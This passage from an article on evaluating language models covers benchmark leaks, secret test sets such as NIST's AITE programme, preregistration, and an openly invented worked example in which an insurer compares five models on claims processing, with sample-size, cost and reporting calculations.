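A milder form of the problem persists. In one family of spatial questions on Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 trials. The team had checked the other three questions in that family for consistent logic, and those produced a total of 11 wrong answers in 324 trials. A test that included only the hard variant would have separated the three models that solved it from the rest, while a test that used any of the other variants instead would have shown almost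 no difference between models.

So a tester should write a template and have a program generate many versions of it. For the seating puzzle, the program could draw four names and a random order, choose some clues that fit, and check all 24 possible orders to confirm that only one satisfies the clues. Every model then gets the same set. Averaging over the versions keeps one lucky combination of names from deciding a comparison, although versions of one template still provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated puzzles.

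Changing the numbers in a puzzle only partly protects a test against leaks. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on data from the Alice puzzle, its accuracy rose from zero to high across the puzzle's versions. A model that has learned the rule "add one to the number of sisters" can answer even versions it has never seen. Testers therefore need new templates from time to time as well as new numbers.

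### Keeping the questions secret

The other defence is to keep the questions away from the companies that train the models. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their exam's questions and held back 432. Models rank almost the same on the public set as on the full exam, with a correlation of 0.97, so a much larger difference in future could be a sign that the public questions have leaked into training data. Private questions can still leak during testing, because using a vendor's API means sending them to the vendor's servers.

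PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a larger scheme of this kind, which NIST announced on 27 July 2026. In the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), researchers can contribute original data and tasks, and NIST runs leading models on them. Developers can also submit their own models and compare them with competitors' models on the same hidden data. Participation is voluntary.

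AITE starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. Other kinds of AI, including language processing, are planned for later. The first of its four phases accepts only a few outside models and tasks, so the programme can't yet rank chat models on reasoning puzzles.

Hiding the test data guards against leaks, but someone still has to choose the domains, their weights and the questions. Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Readers can question ORCA's puppy puzzle because ORCA published it, and they can spot DeepSeek's missing answers because the domain scores are public. A secret test can also publish its domain scores and a few sample questions. According to PYMNTS, NIST itself warns against assuming that early AITE results predict how a model will do in all real uses, because the first version has so few datasets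 and tasks.

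## How would one plan, run and report such a comparison?

Suppose a small insurer uses model A to process home insurance claims and is thinking of switching to model B, C, D or E, each from a different vendor. The model reads a short description of a claim and fills in a table. The study below is invented, results included. Here is one of its cases:

> Maria Lund's washing machine leaked on 3 May and ruined her kitchen floor. She reported it on 20 May. A new floor costs $2,400, and she also wants $300 for a new machine. She pays the first $250 of any claim herself.

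The system prompt gives every model the same rules. The policy covers water damage to the home but not the appliance that leaked, customers have 30 days to report damage, and the insurer inspects the home before paying more than $2,000. The correct table is:

| Cause | Reported in time | Payout | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | yes | 2150 | inspect |

### The plan

Before collecting any data, the insurer writes down these decisions:

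| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | On new claims like these, B, C, D or E fills in more tables correctly than A |
| Main measure | Share of tables with all four entries right, averaged over three wordings and three trials |
| Smallest difference that matters | 5 percentage points |
| Settings | Dated versions, each vendor's own API and default effort, no tools |
| Missing answers | Count as wrong, and appear in their own column |
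| Exclusions | A case leaves the study, for all five models, only if two reviewers who haven't seen the scores agree that its key is wrong |
| Analysis | Four paired comparisons with A, with intervals wide enough to allow for all four |
| Everything else | Exploratory, and labelled that way |

NAAIMES describes such preregistration as best practice, including drafting the results report in advance. The insurer therefore also prepares the results table with empty cells.

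A public registry such as OSF can store a dated copy of the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives a template that asks for the exact prompts, the definition of an invalid reply, the rule for rerunning one, and the rate of invalid replies at which the researcher drops a model. Dropping a model suits a researcher who uses it as a measuring tool, but in a comparison of vendors it would hide a model's weakness, so the insurer keeps every model in the table.

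Registration gives less protection here than in a medical trial, because the models are already available. The insurer could secretly adjust the prompt until B won and then register that prompt. Thomas and colleagues propose running the registered study on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, using two tasks where there was no real effect. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other.

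Some of that is probably chance. On the second task, the models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, and a false finding meant that a model chose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model choosing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so many false findings would not recur with the next model even if nobody had tuned anything.

The insurer wants to choose among these five models, so it can't wait for the next one. It can get similar protection by writing the main test cases after registering the plan, so that nobody can have tried them beforehand.

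Plans sometimes turn out to be wrong. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in a file before the main runs, and committed to leaving it unedited even if they found a flaw. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, includes a table comparing each registered analysis with the one the researchers ran. For one hypothesis, they had planned to exclude empty replies and average the scores within each scenario. Instead, they scored individual replies and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a high harm score. They disclose in the table that GPT-5.2's result would not have been significant under the registered rules (p = 0.08). The insurer should keep a similar list of changes.

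### The pilot sets the number of cases

The insurer debugs its code on five cases, then runs a pilot on 40 others. With three wordings, two trials and five models, the pilot takes 1,200 calls. None of these cases appears in the main test.

NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test, though it says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. That split would leave only about 70 to 100 of the insurer's 345 cases for the comparison. The insurer isn't tuning a prompt for each model, so a small pilot is enough.

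The pilot measures how much the lead of one model over another varies. For a typical pair, the variance has three parts: 0.045 from real differences between cases, 0.030 from wordings that help one model on particular cases, and 0.090 from random changes between trials. Averaging over three wordings divides the second part by 3, and averaging over all nine trials divides the third by 9:

```
variance per case = 0.045 + 0.030/3 + 0.090/9 = 0.065
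cases needed      = 11.15 × 0.065 / 0.05²     = 290
```

This is the usual sample-size formula for a paired comparison with 80% power, but with 11.15 in place of 7.85 to allow for four comparisons. The insurer rounds up to 300. Forty cases give only a rough estimate of the variance, so the true requirement could easily be a third higher or lower. The insurer adds the number to the plan and registers the plan before writing the 300 cases.

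### What 13,500 calls cost, and what to cut

The main test needs 300 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 13,500 calls. Calls in the pilot used about 3,000 output tokens on average, including hidden reasoning, so the main test will use about 40.5 million. Each dollar charged per million output tokens adds $40.50 to the bill. If all five models cost $12 per million, the listed price of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, the output would cost $486. At $50 per million, it would cost $2,025. The input, about 16 million tokens, will cost less. The insurer should recalculate the total using each vendor's price on the day of the test.

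The cases probably cost more than the calls. Writing and checking a case costs about $13 if it takes 20 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, while its 45 calls cost $1.62 at the $12 price. Repeating trials is cheap by comparison, which is a reason to run three even though they add the least information.

If the bill for calls is still too high, the pilot's variances show what to cut:

| Cases × wordings × trials | Calls for five models | Standard error of a lead |
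|---|---|---|
| 300 × 3 × 3 | 13,500 | 1.5 points |
| 300 × 3 × 1 | 4,500 | 1.7 points |
| 300 × 1 × 3 | 4,500 | 1.9 points |
| 100 × 3 × 3 | 4,500 | 2.5 points |
| 300 × 1 × 1 | 1,500 | 2.3 points |

Repeat trials should be the first thing cut to save calls. Running one trial instead of three saves two-thirds of the calls and raises the standard error by only 0.2 points. Cutting the cases to 100 saves the same number of calls but raises the standard error far more. The error is then even larger than when all 300 cases are asked about just once, which takes a third as many calls. The standard errors for the two designs with a single wording are slightly too low, because they leave out the risk that one wording could favour the same model on every case.

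With one trial per wording, the insurer could no longer tell random changes from the effects of wording. A compromise is to keep three trials for 100 randomly chosen cases and run one for the rest, which takes 7,500 calls.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same order of priorities on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, and prompt wording for 2.7%. Using the budget to ask each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding more questions first, then more prompt wordings once the questions ran out.

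The priorities change when a model judges the answers. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. The insurer's comparison doesn't use a model as a judge, because its scoring code checks four entries against a key.

Other methods allocate the remaining calls while the test is running. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes asking every question a few times and then giving more trials to the questions whose results vary most. This can go wrong if the first step has too few trials. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time gives matching results in two trials 68% of the time, and the method would then assign that question no more trials.

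*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per configuration, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) ends trials once the estimates are precise enough, which removed 57–97% of the planned trials in a test with 200 items and ten trials of each. A plan with only three trials per wording has fewer trials to cut. The insurer would also have to register the stopping rule, since stopping whenever B is ahead would bias the result.

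### The run

The harness groups the calls into sets of five, one for each model, all with the same case, wording and trial number. It shuffles the order of the sets and sends the five calls in each set in random order, within seconds of one another. It runs all first trials on day 1, all second trials on day 2 and all third trials on day 3, so each model fills in 900 tables a day.

On day 2, D's service goes down for 40 minutes and 67 calls fail. The retry rule covers only technical faults, such as a timeout or a "too many requests" error. The harness tries the failed calls three more times, then once more in the evening, and all 67 succeed. It never retries a refusal, a wrong answer or a badly formatted table, because that would give some models extra chances.

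Epoch AI has used two rules for technical faults. When it compared hosting companies, it retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining errors as failures, so the score included the quality of the service. For its public benchmark results, it reports a score only once no errors remain, except in extreme cases. The insurer's rule is closer to the second, because the insurer wants to know how well the models fill in tables and can judge outages separately.

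Every call leaves a record like this one:

```
purpose: main test     code version: 7f3a2c     set: 1312
case: 118              wording: 2               trial: 2
model requested: model-d-2026-11-04             route: vendor's API
model returned:  model-d-2026-11-04             stop reason: complete
sent: day 2, 10:42:07  finished: 10:42:51       retries: 1 (rate limit)
tokens in: 1,214       tokens out: 3,870        request and reply: saved
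```

The "purpose" entry, which NAAIMES recommends, keeps debugging runs out of the results. The harness also compares the two model names and stops if they differ, as the researchers did in the physics study. Because a model can change under the same name, the insurer compares each model's accuracy from day to day. The difference between two days has a standard error of about 1 point from chance alone, so a jump of 3 points would need an explanation.

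Before scoring, a script replaces the model names with random labels so that the people checking the scoring code's work aren't shown which model wrote each table. They read 20 accepted and 20 rejected tables from each model, 200 in all, and find that the code rejects "2,150" because of the comma. The insurer corrects the code, rescores all 13,500 saved replies and adds the correction to its list of changes.

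A fresh sample of 200 tables, 100 accepted and 100 rejected, contains no errors. The overall error rate is therefore probably below 3% in each group. For a single model, 20 tables can rule out only error rates above about 14%.

### The results

| Model | Accuracy (95% interval) | Lead over A (adjusted interval) | All nine trials right | No answer | Cost per 1,000 tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
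| A (in use) | 86.0% ±3.0 | – | 74% | 0.3% | $44 |
| B | 91.4% ±2.3 | +5.4 (1.7 to 9.1) | 80% | 0.2% | $38 |
| C | 88.1% ±2.6 | +2.1 (−1.4 to 5.6) | 70% | 1.2% | $34 |
| D | 85.2% ±3.1 | −0.8 (−4.8 to 3.2) | 70% | 0.4% | $17 |
| E | 78.3% ±3.8 | −7.7 (−12.2 to −3.2) | 56% | 2.6% | $6 |

The intervals for the leads extend 2.5 standard errors on either side instead of the usual two, to allow for the four comparisons. "All nine trials right" is the share of cases that a model solved on every trial with every wording. Counting all the missing answers as correct would raise C's lead to 3.0 points and reduce E's deficit to 5.4, but wouldn't change which intervals include zero.

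The insurer's conclusion takes two sentences:

> On home insurance claims like these, at default settings, the share of tables filled in correctly was 5.4 percentage points higher for model B than for model A (interval 1.7 to 9.1). The results do not show whether B's true lead reaches the 5 points that would justify switching.

The second sentence may disappoint a manager who paid for a study designed around a five-point difference. But the insurer chose 300 cases only to distinguish a five-point lead from zero. Even if B's true lead were eight points, showing that it exceeded five would take about 800 cases. The insurer could still reasonably switch models based on the best estimate, especially if switching is easy to undo.

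The conclusion omits B's win over C because the plan didn't include that comparison. It also omits an exploratory result for D, whose interval rules out a deficit of five points or more. D costs less than half as much as A, but for a firm with 10,000 claims a year, choosing D over A would save only about $270. At that volume, B's measured lead over A would mean about 540 more correct tables a year, so accuracy matters far more than price here.

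### What to publish

Someone who wants to rerun the study needs:

- the registered plan and the list of changes
- the system prompt, all three wordings, the output schema and every setting
- the harness and scoring code, with version numbers
- one row per trial, with the model, case, wording, day, mark and reason for any missing answer
- the raw replies and logs
- the price of each model and the date the insurer looked it up

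Publishing all 300 cases would let developers train future models on them. The insurer could instead publish 60 with their answers and share the rest with people who agree not to post them. Anyone could still use the published rows to repeat the analysis, including a comparison of B with C. Raw replies can also reveal the private cases if a model restates the facts, so the insurer should release raw replies only for the 60 public cases.

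### How the plan compares with NIST's draft

NIST's guidance on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, covers most of these steps. NIST took comments on the January 2026 draft until 31 March and had apparently not finalised it by early December. The news list of NIST's AI centre showed no final version, but the list is incomplete and omits even the January draft. NAAIMES' guidance still linked to the draft in July.

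| What the draft asks for | What the insurer did |
|---|---|
| A written objective and intended use | Registered the claim and the five-point threshold |
| A test that measures the ability in question | Wrote cases that imitate its own claims |
| Comparability between models | Used the same cases, wordings and scoring for all five |
| Results that carry over to real use | Used its own rules and the API it would use at work |
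| Cost control | Ran a pilot before choosing the number of calls |
| Measures of uncertainty | Gave an interval for every score and lead |
| Claims no broader than the evidence | Limited its conclusion to claims like these |

The left-hand column draws on Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* and on Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In the comment, Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Peter Kirgis and Arvind Narayanan mainly object that NIST's draft concentrates on what models can do, and they want reliability to be a separate objective. They also want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

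One study of AI agents divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a model can identify when it is likely to fail) and safety, which includes how harmful the failures are. Its evidence comes from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The study used a limited set of benchmarks, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

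Their argument is convincing for a company that wants to process claims without a person checking each one, and it exposes two gaps in the insurer's plan. The column for nine correct trials covers consistency and one kind of robustness. But the main measure treats a payout that is wrong by $10 the same as one that is wrong by $10,000, and the study doesn't test whether a model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. The insurer can calculate the size of the payout errors from its saved replies. To measure predictability, it would have to add a confidence entry to the table and run the test again. If low confidence predicted mistakes, staff could check only the low-confidence claims, and a less accurate model whose confidence better predicted its mistakes might then be the better choice.
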